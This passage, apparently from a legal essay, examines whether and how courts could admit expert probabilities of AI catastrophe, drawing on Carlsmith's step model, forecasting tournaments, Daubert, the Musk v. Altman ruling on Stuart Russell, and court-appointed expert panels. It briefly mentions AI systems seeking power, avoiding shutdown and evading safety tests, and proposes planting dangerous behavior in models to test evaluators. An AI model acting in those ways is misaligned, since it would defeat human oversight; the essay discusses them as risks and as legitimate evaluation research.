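The two sides could describe each other's positions well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. They also searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap.

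The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. The skeptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. The skeptics generally expected slower change that would give humans time to respond, while the concerned group thought that very capable AI could arrive within decades and would be hard to control. Eight weeks of discussion did not change these general expectations about how the world works, so a few days of cross-examination are unlikely to. But twenty-two people is a small sample, and the Institute chose them because they disagreed.

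### Multiplying the steps

Some experts estimate the probability of catastrophe by breaking the path to it into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which considers the period to 2070, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied these probabilities together. The last two columns show how the total changes if somebody is 10 percentage points more optimistic or pessimistic about each of the first five steps.

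| Step | Carlsmith | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that plans and pursues goals becomes feasible | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
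| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **1.8%** | **12%** |

Colleagues might not bother to argue about ten points on one step, but over five steps, differences of ten points either way make one total almost seven times the other. With differences of 20 points either way, the totals are about 0.5 percent and 25 percent. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report assigned their own probabilities to his steps, and their totals ranged from below 1 in 100,000 to above 75 percent. Carlsmith later raised his own total to more than 10 percent.

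Nate Soares, one of those reviewers, objected that this method tends to make the total too low. People rarely give a step more than 90 percent, and six steps at 90 percent multiply to only 53 percent. They may also forget that the earlier steps are evidence about the later ones. For example, if safe AI has turned out to be very hard to build, dangerous systems are more likely to escape control. The calculation also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

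The method is still useful in court because it shows where two experts disagree. If they agree about everything except the third step, lawyers can question them about how hard safe AI is to build. The method also separates disasters that could lead to a lawsuit from those that would leave nobody alive or able to bring one. Carlsmith's first four steps end in more than $1 trillion of damage, and their probabilities multiply to about 13.5 percent, more than twice his total for an existential catastrophe.

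### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that the estimates rest on personal judgment, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no theory that predicts what advanced AI will do. An astronomer, by contrast, can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from known physics.

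Forecasters can sometimes earn trust through their track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this works badly for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.01 percent, and it doesn't happen. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so the first forecaster's penalty is only about 0.0001 larger. When an event does happen, the gap between the penalties for forecasts of 60 and 70 percent is about 700 times as large. So a forecaster could exaggerate every small risk a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

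They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a state restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is a poor reason even if it is right. They favor policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies to the general objection in the AI Impacts *FAQ*. She argues that deciding whether to regulate a technology or rush it already involves a guess about its dangers. She thinks the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The surveys also disproved the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. But she calls the figures rough estimates and says there is little reason to think them highly reliable, so she concedes much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about precision.

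A second reply is that superforecasters have shown measurable skill at predicting events that, like an AI catastrophe, had no exact precedent, such as whether a particular leader would lose power. But they answered hundreds of such questions and learned the results within months or a few years. Nobody can check their estimates of AI catastrophe that way.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should rely on the difference between 5 and 10 percent, but their conclusion has a different effect in court. A government that ignores the estimates can still regulate for other reasons, while plaintiffs with no other evidence of the probability may lose because they must prove their case. A rough estimate could be enough if every credible figure for the risk reduction fell on the same side of the break-even probability, but in the example case the figures fall on both sides.

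### What later AI progress shows

Some of the 2022 tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Institute asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance on average, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests of AI, and the superforecasters were further off.

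AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. In the 2022 survey, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, and Portfolio reports that it had reached 2042 by the end of 2024. But Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 15 of 18 specific tasks moved later between 2016 and 2023, so the researchers had not underestimated progress on every task.

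The Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This weakens an argument that a plaintiff's lawyer could make, that the superforecasters were more wrong about AI progress and so the jury should distrust their low estimates of catastrophe. The argument still has some force against a witness whose low estimate depended on slow progress, because the Institute's own panel thinks rapid progress raises the risk.

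A forecast of catastrophe depends on more than how fast AI improves. In Carlsmith's calculation, speed mostly affects the first step, while the third and fourth concern whether people can build safe systems and whether unsafe ones do serious damage. Someone who predicted the Olympiad result correctly might still be badly wrong about those later steps. A superforecaster who missed it could raise the probability of the first step from 65 percent to 100 percent, but if the other steps stayed the same, Carlsmith's total would rise only from about 5 percent to 8 percent.

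## Whether a jury may hear a subjective probability

A jury can weigh the figures of experts A, B and C only if the judge lets it hear them. In a federal court, the judge would decide that mainly under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony. In March 2026, a federal judge in California kept AI extinction probabilities from the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, mainly because the witness was passing on other people's figures. That reasoning does not rule out testimony from an expert who can explain and defend their own figure.

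### What Rule 702 requires

Under Rule 702, a qualified expert may give an opinion if the party calling the expert shows the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. The expert's specialized knowledge must help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. The testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and be the product of reliable principles and methods. The opinion must also reflect a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

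The words "more likely than not" were added to the rule in December 2023. Capra (2024), the reporter for the committee that drafted the change, describes it in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. Many judges had been treating thin data and misapplied methods as weaknesses for the jury to weigh. The committee wrote in its official note that those rulings were incorrect, because the judge must settle these questions before the jury hears the testimony.

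The judge has to find only that C probably reached the figure of 1 in 100 by applying a reliable method reliably, not that the figure is probably right. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for federal judges, judges should not prefer one valid theory to another and should admit conflicting opinions if each is reliable. A judge could therefore admit testimony from both A and C, although their figures differ by a factor of 10,000.

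An expert who offers only the total risk from AI would have trouble meeting the first requirement, that the testimony help the jury, because the jury needs to know the risk reduction.

The fourth requirement limits how strongly an expert can state an opinion. Capra had proposed an explicit ban on overstatement, but some committee members feared it would lead to arguments about whether words like "definitely" went too far. The committee instead reworded the requirement so that judges compare the opinion itself with what the method can support. The committee's note advises forensic experts, such as those who match bullets to guns, not to claim certainty if their method is subjective. An expert who swore to a 99.9 percent chance of extinction would invite the same objection. C would too, if C presented 1 in 100 as exact and couldn't explain why it wasn't 1 in 300.

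The note also helps C somewhat, because it assumes that experts with subjective methods can sometimes testify. Capra considers virtually all forensic disciplines subjective, with no established error rate, and courts have admitted them for decades. But he thinks courts have been much too lenient with them, and a judge who agrees may not want to be as lenient with forecasters.

### The Daubert factors

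For seventy years the leading test came from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about a lie detector. Courts that followed it admitted a scientific method only if scientists in the field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), families claimed that an anti-nausea drug taken during pregnancy had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test under Rule 702 and that trial judges had to examine reliability themselves. It suggested five factors:

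- whether anyone can test the method, or has tested it;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control how experts use it;
- how widely scientists in the field accept it.

A personal probability of catastrophe does poorly on most of these. Nobody can test C's figure by waiting to see what happens, and nobody knows the error rate of such forecasts. Reviewers have examined some published estimates, including Carlsmith's, but C's figure for this particular precaution is probably new. Forecasting tournaments have rules for asking questions and scoring answers, but a scientist who gives a number in an interview follows no such rules. Some computer scientists, including Narayanan and Kapoor, do not accept such figures because they think them too unreliable to guide policy.

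The developer's lawyers could also use the testimony itself to argue about error. If there is a correct figure, either A or C must be wrong by a factor of at least 100, because their figures are 10,000 times apart. A method that allows two qualified people to differ that much looks unreliable. The plaintiffs could reply that the judge must assess each expert's work separately, and that A may have done it badly. That is fair, but the plaintiffs would then have to show what C did better.

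The Supreme Court called its list flexible, and no factor is decisive. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the judges asked whether the experts' opinions had grown out of research done independently of the lawsuit. As the National Academies explain, experts without such research had to describe exactly how they reached their conclusions and cite an objective source, such as a journal article, showing that at least a recognized minority of scientists in their field used the same method. The families' experts failed this test.

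An expert who published an estimate of AI risk years before the lawsuit has an advantage here, and holding a minority view doesn't necessarily rule out the testimony. C's estimate of how much the precaution would have reduced the risk lacks that advantage, since C almost certainly made it for the trial. But a distinction in the same chapter could excuse this. Scientists can study whether a drug causes birth defects before anyone sues, but nobody can investigate what caused a particular child's injury until the injury has happened. Similarly, C could study AI risk in general beforehand, but had no reason to study this developer's missing precaution until the catastrophe.

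### The expert's word and the expert's experience

In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data. C might have excellent data on how often AI systems evade safety tests, but C would still have to give reasons for each step from those data to a 1 in 10 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe.

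*Joiner* also bars appeals courts from reversing these rulings except for an abuse of discretion. So one trial judge could admit C's testimony and another could exclude it based on the same report, and an appeals court might uphold both rulings.

In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), an engineer inspected a blown tire and blamed a defect because he found too few signs of misuse. The Court held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience, and that they may use the *Daubert* factors where those make sense. An expert must be as rigorous in court as a good practitioner would be at work. The Court upheld the exclusion of the engineer's opinion.

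Experience can still be enough. The Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff, and suggested asking whether others in the trade would accept the tester's preparation. Someone can also check the tester's answers against bottles whose contents are known. An AI researcher gets the same kind of feedback on predictions about whether a model will pass a test or a safeguard will hold for a week, but has never had any on predictions about catastrophes. Under *Kumho Tire*, a court therefore has more reason to admit C's opinion about the share of the risk that the precaution would have removed than C's opinion about the total risk.

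In *Engilis v. Monsanto Co.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied the amended rule and upheld the exclusion of a doctor's opinion that the weedkiller Roundup had caused a man's cancer. The court rejected a presumption in favor of admitting expert testimony and confirmed that a judge may test an expert's reasoning as well as the expert's formal method. A judge could therefore test the reasoning behind a personal probability even if the expert used no formal method to reach it.

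### Russell's testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, claiming that the company he had helped found as a nonprofit had abandoned its charitable mission for profit. His expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude him. In its motion, OpenAI called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views speculative and alarmist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*.

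Russell had already answered questions under oath in December 2025, when a lawyer asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at almost everything. In the passages quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell called this "the right question." He said he didn't know where the widely quoted estimates came from, and described a 25 percent figure from the economist Daron Acemoglu as a "best guess." Asked again, he said a reliable percentage was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. The figure he did offer, 1 in 100 million a year, was the extinction risk he thought humanity would accept, and he saw no reason to believe the actual risk was anywhere near that low.

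At a hearing on March 13, 2026, OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell an estimated risk of 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years and argued that the estimate had no scientific basis, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. He also warned that jurors might worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers did not quantify the risk, and they said Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed. A yearly risk of 1 to 3 percent adds up to about 10 to 26 percent over ten years, which is close to some of the leaders' estimates. OpenAI's lawyer may therefore have been converting their figures into a yearly rate.

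The judge ruled in writing on March 25, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years, then considered his four opinions in turn.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant to the case | Admitted |
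| Without more progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Irrelevant to the case | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Based only on Russell's say-so and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

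The objection to the third opinion was based directly on *Joiner*. The judge rejected the objection because Russell had worked in the field for decades, including on AI safety policy, and cited evidence of massive private investment in AI. His experience and the data were both directly relevant to what companies have reasons to do.

She gave two reasons for excluding the fourth opinion. First, she wrote that an expert can't serve as a "conduit" for hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Russell had cited other people's probabilities of human extinction, and OpenAI complained that he had not analyzed them himself. Musk's side had confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt them as his own opinion. Second, she cited Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs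 the evidence's value as proof. She applied the rule to the opinion "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities."

Russell's summary of his fourth opinion contained no number, which led to a second argument on April 30, before the jury came in. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo read the order as barring only numerical estimates. The judge disagreed and ruled that Russell could say nothing about catastrophe or extinction.

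The judge's reasons partly supported Molo's reading, since they all concerned the probabilities, but she had granted the motion against the whole opinion. On April 30 she also gave the broader reason that the lawsuit was about a charitable trust. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, in remarks quoted at length in NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

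Russell testified the following week. According to AP, he told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who become psychotic, and said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage. The jurors still heard the most alarming claim, that AI could kill everyone, from Musk, who described this worry when explaining why he had helped to start OpenAI. He had the least expertise of the witnesses on that risk, but a witness can usually explain his own motives without qualifying as an expert under Rule 702.

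### An estimate the same judge admitted

The same order admitted another number that rested heavily on judgment. Musk's damages expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value. From this he calculated that Musk could be entitled to between $79 billion and $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft objected that he had followed no accepted method and had picked convenient factors.

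Wazzan had used four factors: Musk's share of the money given to OpenAI before he left in 2018, the ownership stake proposed for him in a 2017 plan, his stake in his own AI company, xAI, and his contributions other than money. The US District Court for the Northern District of California admitted the estimate because Wazzan's report explained why each factor was relevant and how the factors together led to his range. He also cited financial literature and had funded startups himself. The judge excused the lack of an accepted method because Silicon Valley startups are hard to value and the facts of the case were unusual. She left the complaint that he had picked convenient factors to the jury, as a question of how much weight the estimate deserved.

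Under the 2023 amendment, a judge can leave a complaint like that to the jury only after finding that the expert had a sufficient basis. The judge here seems to have done so, since she went through Wazzan's evidence first. A stricter judge might still have asked why those four factors lead to 50 percent rather than 30.

The main difference from Russell's fourth opinion is that Wazzan put forward the number as his own and showed how he got it. OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine him about each factor, but asking Russell why Acemoglu believed 25 percent would have been pointless. C could cite the ruling on Wazzan to argue that a new kind of question doesn't need an established method. But Wazzan's subject was easier, because investors divide up startups all the time and he could compare his answer with actual ownership stakes. C has no past catastrophes to compare an estimate with.

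### What the ruling leaves open

Nobody had to prove the probability of a catastrophe in *Musk v. Altman*, because it was not a negligence case. Rule 403 requires a judge to compare a figure's value as proof with the prejudice it may cause, and such a figure had almost no value there. In the example case, by contrast, the risk reduction is one side of the Hand formula, and excluding C could end the lawsuit.

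The prejudice would also be different. OpenAI's lawyer worried that jurors would become afraid, but jurors in the example case would already know that a catastrophe had happened, which might instead make them too ready to believe a high estimate. A judge could warn them about hindsight without excluding the testimony.

The order did not decide whether an expert may testify to a probability that the expert adopts and explains. Nor did it discuss Rule 703, which allows experts to rely on material the jury could not otherwise hear if others in their field would reasonably rely on it. C could use the AI Impacts survey as one input under that rule. But C's lawyers could tell the jury the survey's median only if its value in helping jurors evaluate C's opinion substantially outweighed its prejudicial effect. They would do better to call someone who ran the survey, whom the other side could question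 about its wording and low response rate. The judge made a similar distinction for news articles, excluding testimony that repeated a *Wall Street Journal* article but allowing questions to a former OpenAI board member about an article she had co-written.

Other judges do not have to follow the order, and an appeals court may never review it. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached their duty (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*), so an appeal would mostly concern the filing deadline.

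### Estimates from the developer's own executives

Plaintiffs may have an easier way to get a number before the jury. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. The rule also covers statements that a company's employees made, while they worked there, about matters within the scope of their jobs.

If the victims of a catastrophe sued Anthropic, they could offer its chief executive's statement that there was a 25 percent chance of things going really badly. They could probably also offer Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent for extinction within a decade, because his job is to study how to make AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic might object that he was giving a personal view, but under the rule, the subject must have been part of his job, and the company need not have authorized the statement. Neither estimate would be exempt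 from the hearsay rule in a suit against OpenAI, since neither man speaks for that company.

Timing also matters, because the hearsay exemption for employees' statements doesn't cover a warning posted after a resignation, even if the same warning would have qualified a week earlier. When Musk wanted to use a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he had left, the US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded them as hearsay. According to The Decoder, Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would most likely end the world. That prediction would be admissible against Altman himself, subject to the other rules, but against OpenAI only if he already worked there when he made it. OpenAI was founded that same year.

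Courts have traditionally not required a party's own statements to rest on firsthand knowledge or meet the usual limits on opinions. A jury might therefore hear a chief executive's guess after the judge has excluded a professor's more careful estimate. The executive's figure would still have to be relevant and satisfy Rule 403. Estimates like those made so far would help the plaintiffs show that the developer took the danger seriously, and would embarrass a developer that relied on expert A. But they don't include an estimate of risk reduction, so the plaintiffs would still need an expert like C.

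### State courts

Federal judges apply the federal evidence rules even when the claim arises under state law, as Musk's did. State courts use their own rules. Most states now follow *Daubert* or a similar standard, but several large ones, including New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, still use the general acceptance test from *Frye*.

The *Frye* test can be stricter or looser than Rule 702 for a witness like C, because it usually applies only to new scientific methods. If the judge treats estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe as such a method, the plaintiffs must show that the field generally accepts it, which would be very hard. If the judge treats C's figure as an ordinary opinion based on training and experience, the test may not apply, and C could testify after much less scrutiny than in federal court.

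California courts, in a state where many AI developers are based, also ask whether scientists generally accept a new technique. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's supreme court added that judges must exclude speculative opinions of any kind. It upheld the exclusion of testimony from an expert who had estimated a small dental implant company's lost profits at anywhere from about $200 million to more than $1 billion, depending on how innovative the jury thought the company was. A developer could compare C with that expert if C gave the jury a wide range of probabilities and no reasoned way to choose among them. Nevada's supreme court has declined to make the *Daubert* factors binding, which leaves its trial judges more freedom to admit such testimony.

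### What a better-founded opinion would show

C's best chance is to adopt the figure, list what went into it and explain how each part affects the result, as Wazzan did. C's risk reduction of 1 in 100 is a 1 in 10 chance that the system would cause the catastrophe, multiplied by a 1 in 10 chance that another round of testing would have prevented it.

The second part can be tested by experiment. Suppose C's team takes copies of the developer's system, trains dangerous behavior into them, and asks testers who don't know what to look for to run the omitted round of tests. If the testers find and fix the behavior in 20 of 200 trials, the share is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 15 percent. C could then give the judge a method that others can repeat and a measure of its error. The developer would object that planted behavior may be easier to find than dangerous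 behavior that arises on its own, but jurors can follow that kind of objection.

The 1 in 10 is much harder to defend. C would have to break the estimate into steps, give evidence for each one, and address the facts that suggest a lower probability, such as the developer's earlier releases that did no harm. C should also explain why B, looking at the same system, arrived at 1 in 100. A record of accurate forecasts on related questions would help C. Some methods of combining forecasts also use such records to give better forecasters more weight.

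But C does not have to defend the exact number. If the precaution would have removed 10 percent of the risk, the developer was negligent under the Hand formula as long as the total risk was above 1 in 200, because a tenth of that is the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000. C's estimate of 1 in 10 could be almost twenty times too high without changing the result. C would also be claiming less by testifying that the total risk was "above 1 in 200" than by testifying that it was 1 in 10, so a judge could more easily find that C's method supports the opinion.

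Even then, a careful judge could admit or exclude the total, perhaps after appointing an independent expert under Rule 706 to advise on it. The developer's experts would have to meet the same standard, and A's 1 in 1,000,000 is no easier to verify than C's 1 in 100. But if the judge excluded all three experts for the same reason, the developer would usually win, because the plaintiffs have the burden of proof.

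## Experts appointed by the court

If the judge lets A, B and C all testify, the jurors have to decide which of them to believe about a subject they don't know. Learned Hand described this difficulty in 1901 in *Historical and Practical Considerations Regarding Expert Testimony*. He asked how jurors could judge between two statements that both rested on experience they lacked, since jurors who could do that would not have needed the experts.

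Hand pointed out that English courts drew on expertise before each side began hiring its own experts. In the fourteenth century, a man accused of selling bad food in London faced a jury of cooks and fishmongers, and judges sometimes called in surgeons to advise them about wounds. Hand wanted to return to neutral advice, from a board of experts or a single expert whom neither side had called. The board would tell the jury which general propositions from its field applied to the case, and the jury would still decide the facts.

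Saks (2023) calls Hand's problem the "expert dilemma." Jurors who can't assess the science may rely on whichever witness seems more credible, which Saks considers "more of an illusion than a solution." In the example case, the experts' credentials and manner would be very little help in judging whether the total risk was B's 1 in 100 or C's 1 in 10. Judges are not much better placed. According to the National Academies, Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in *Daubert* that the Court was asking trial judges to become "amateur scientists." Sidak (2013), who had recently served as a neutral expert in a patent case before Judge Posner, writes in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* that opposing economists can confound a judge as well as a jury.

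### How Rule 706 works

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint an expert, either at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The judge must first give the parties a chance to object and may ask them for nominations, but can choose someone neither side suggested. The expert has to agree to serve.

The expert must report any findings to both sides. Either side may question the expert under oath before the trial, call them as a witness and cross-examine them. The parties keep their own experts, so in the example case the jury would hear the court expert's figure as well as those of A, B and C.

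In most civil cases the parties pay the expert in whatever shares the judge orders, and the judge can shift the cost to the loser afterwards. According to *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), a judge may order one party to advance the whole fee. That could matter after a catastrophe, when the victims may have little money and the developer may have a lot.

The judge also decides whether to tell the jury that the court chose the expert. Some of the judges Cecil and Willging interviewed thought jurors should know, because it helps them assess credibility. Other judges warned jurors not to give the expert extra weight. In one trial, the side that the expert favored called the witness "with great flourish" and had the appointment order read aloud. According to the National Academies, some appeals courts advise judges not to call even a party's witness an "expert" in front of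 the jury because the word could sound like an endorsement, and telling jurors that the court chose the witness is a much stronger endorsement.

### Why judges rarely appoint experts

In 1988 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked all 537 active federal trial judges whether they had ever used Rule 706. Of the 431 who answered, 86 had, 45 of them only once. Sidak still described the practice as rare in 2013.

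Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why courts rarely appoint experts. Fifty considered an appointment an extraordinary step that few cases justify. Thirty-nine mentioned respect for the adversarial system, in which each side presents its own evidence and attacks the other's. Fewer judges had trouble finding a neutral expert or arranging payment, noticed the need too late, or knew little about the procedure. The parties seldom propose an appointment, and the judge was the first to suggest one in 54 of 61 cases.

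One judge made a more basic objection: "To appoint an expert is to decide the case." The interviews mostly support this. Of 58 judges who described how the disputed issue was resolved, only two reported a result inconsistent with the expert's advice. In a series of asbestos trials, 13 of 16 juries agreed with the court's expert about whether the plaintiff had an asbestos-related disease.

These figures probably exaggerate the influence of the appointment itself. Judges tend to appoint an expert when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, and any competent new witness might then change the result. Cecil and Willging also mention a laboratory study in which jurors gave a court's expert no more weight than a party's. But the example case is evenly balanced, so a single appointed expert who agreed with B would probably win it for the developer, and one who agreed with C would probably win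 it for the victims. The judge would be making the choice between B and C earlier, when picking the expert.

### The breast implant panels

In the 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that the silicone had caused diseases of the connective tissue and immune system. Two federal judges appointed panels of scientists to help, and *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compares the panels.

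Judge Robert Jones in Oregon had about 70 cases and 25 motions to exclude the plaintiffs' experts. In 1996 he appointed four advisers, in immunology, epidemiology, rheumatology and biochemistry. He relied on the court's general powers instead of Rule 706 because he wanted them to advise him rather than testify at trial. He asked them whether each expert had used reliable data and sound methods, and whether these supported the expert's conclusions. The advisers took about four months and cost about $76,000, which the parties shared. Three of them found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The epidemiologist was more favorable to the plaintiffs, but Jones also excluded the epidemiological testimony, on other grounds.

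Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama was managing about 27,000 breast implant cases before they went back to other courts for trial. He appointed a panel of scientists under Rule 706 to answer the general question of whether implants can cause the diseases at issue. He had six neutral people pick the scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1996). Business Insurance's *Judge convenes medical panel to assess breast implant claims* (1997) lists the members as an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. They recorded their testimony on video so that juries around the country could watch it.

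This panel took three years and cost about $1 million, mostly from the courts' own budget, plus more than $1 million for lawyers to represent the panelists when the parties questioned them. The plaintiffs tried to have a member removed because of his dealings with one of the manufacturers, but Pointer refused.

The panels found no evidence that silicone implants cause disease throughout the body, according to a commentary in The Scientist's *Expert Witnesses*. Hooper and colleagues report that independent scientific reviews later reached consistent conclusions. This is good evidence that a court's panel can assess a body of research well, although the later reviewers read many of the same studies. But Hooper and colleagues recommend such panels only for extraordinary cases, because they are slow and expensive and suitable people are hard to find. A suit over $100 billion in losses would easily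 qualify, and $2 million would be a trivial part of its cost.

### The C8 Science Panel

The parties can also create a panel themselves. DuPont used the chemical C8 (PFOA) to make Teflon at a factory near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and C8 got into the local drinking water. Residents sued in 2001. In a 2004 settlement, the two sides agreed to choose three epidemiologists together and let them decide which diseases had a "probable link" to C8. The settlement defined this as a link that was more likely than not, given the available scientific evidence.

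Both sides agreed in advance on what would follow from the panel's findings. If the panel found a probable link, DuPont would not dispute that C8 could cause the disease in the residents covered by the settlement, but it could still argue that something else had made a particular person ill. If the panel found no probable link, the residents gave up their claims for that disease.

The panel also had far more data than most courts see. The residents' lawyers used a $70 million payment from DuPont to collect medical histories and blood samples from about 69,000 people, and DuPont also paid for the panel's work. After about seven years, the panel had found probable links to six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease, and no probable link to dozens of others. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle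 about 3,500 lawsuits.

The agreement worked partly because neither side knew what the panel would find. In the example case, the developer and the victims could similarly agree to accept whatever risk reduction a panel found. They would be less likely to agree once they knew the panel's members, because many AI experts have already published estimates of the risk.

### A disputed flood probability in Germany

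The breast implant and C8 panels decided whether something caused disease. In *Lliuya v. RWE*, a German court needed the probability of a disaster that had not happened.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, about 25 kilometers from a glacial lake, according to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025). In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, arguing that its emissions had helped melt the glaciers and so increased the risk that the lake would flood his home. He sought 17,000 euros toward flood defenses, SpaceDaily reported. He wanted RWE to pay a share of the cost in proportion to its share of global emissions. His side initially put RWE's share of emissions at 0.47 percent, and the figure had dropped to 0.38 percent by the time of the decision, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

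German courts normally appoint the experts themselves. According to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm appointed two experts, visited the site in Peru in May 2022, and held a two-day expert hearing in March 2025. The experts put the chance of a flood wave reaching Lliuya's house within 30 years at 1 percent, and said the water would be at most 20 centimeters deep, too shallow to damage the structure.

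Lliuya's own expert thought the chance was 10 or even 20 percent. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) reports that Lliuya objected that the court's experts had not allowed enough for climate change. Warming permafrost weakens the rock, which makes a flood wave more likely. On May 28, 2025, the court sided with its own experts and dismissed the claim. It had accepted that such a claim was possible in principle, and Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE landmark ruling against major greenhouse gas emitters* says it devoted 56 pages of the judgment to that question. So Lliuya lost on the evidence about his house, ten years after filing a claim for 17,000 euros. Under German rules the loser ordinarily pays the costs, including the experts' fees.

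The same kind of disagreement would come up in an AI case. Estimates based on past conditions are too low if the danger is growing, which was the claimant's complaint about the permafrost. A could point to the developer's earlier releases, and C could reply that those systems were less capable. The experts appointed by the Hamm court did not resolve the disagreement about method, but they gave the court a reason to prefer one side's answer.

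That choice also mattered less than it might seem. If the court's experts were right about the depth of the water, the building would have been safe even with a 20 percent chance of a flood. In the example case, the court can't avoid choosing a probability, because everyone agrees that the loss is $100 billion and only the probability is in dispute.

### Science courts and concurrent evidence

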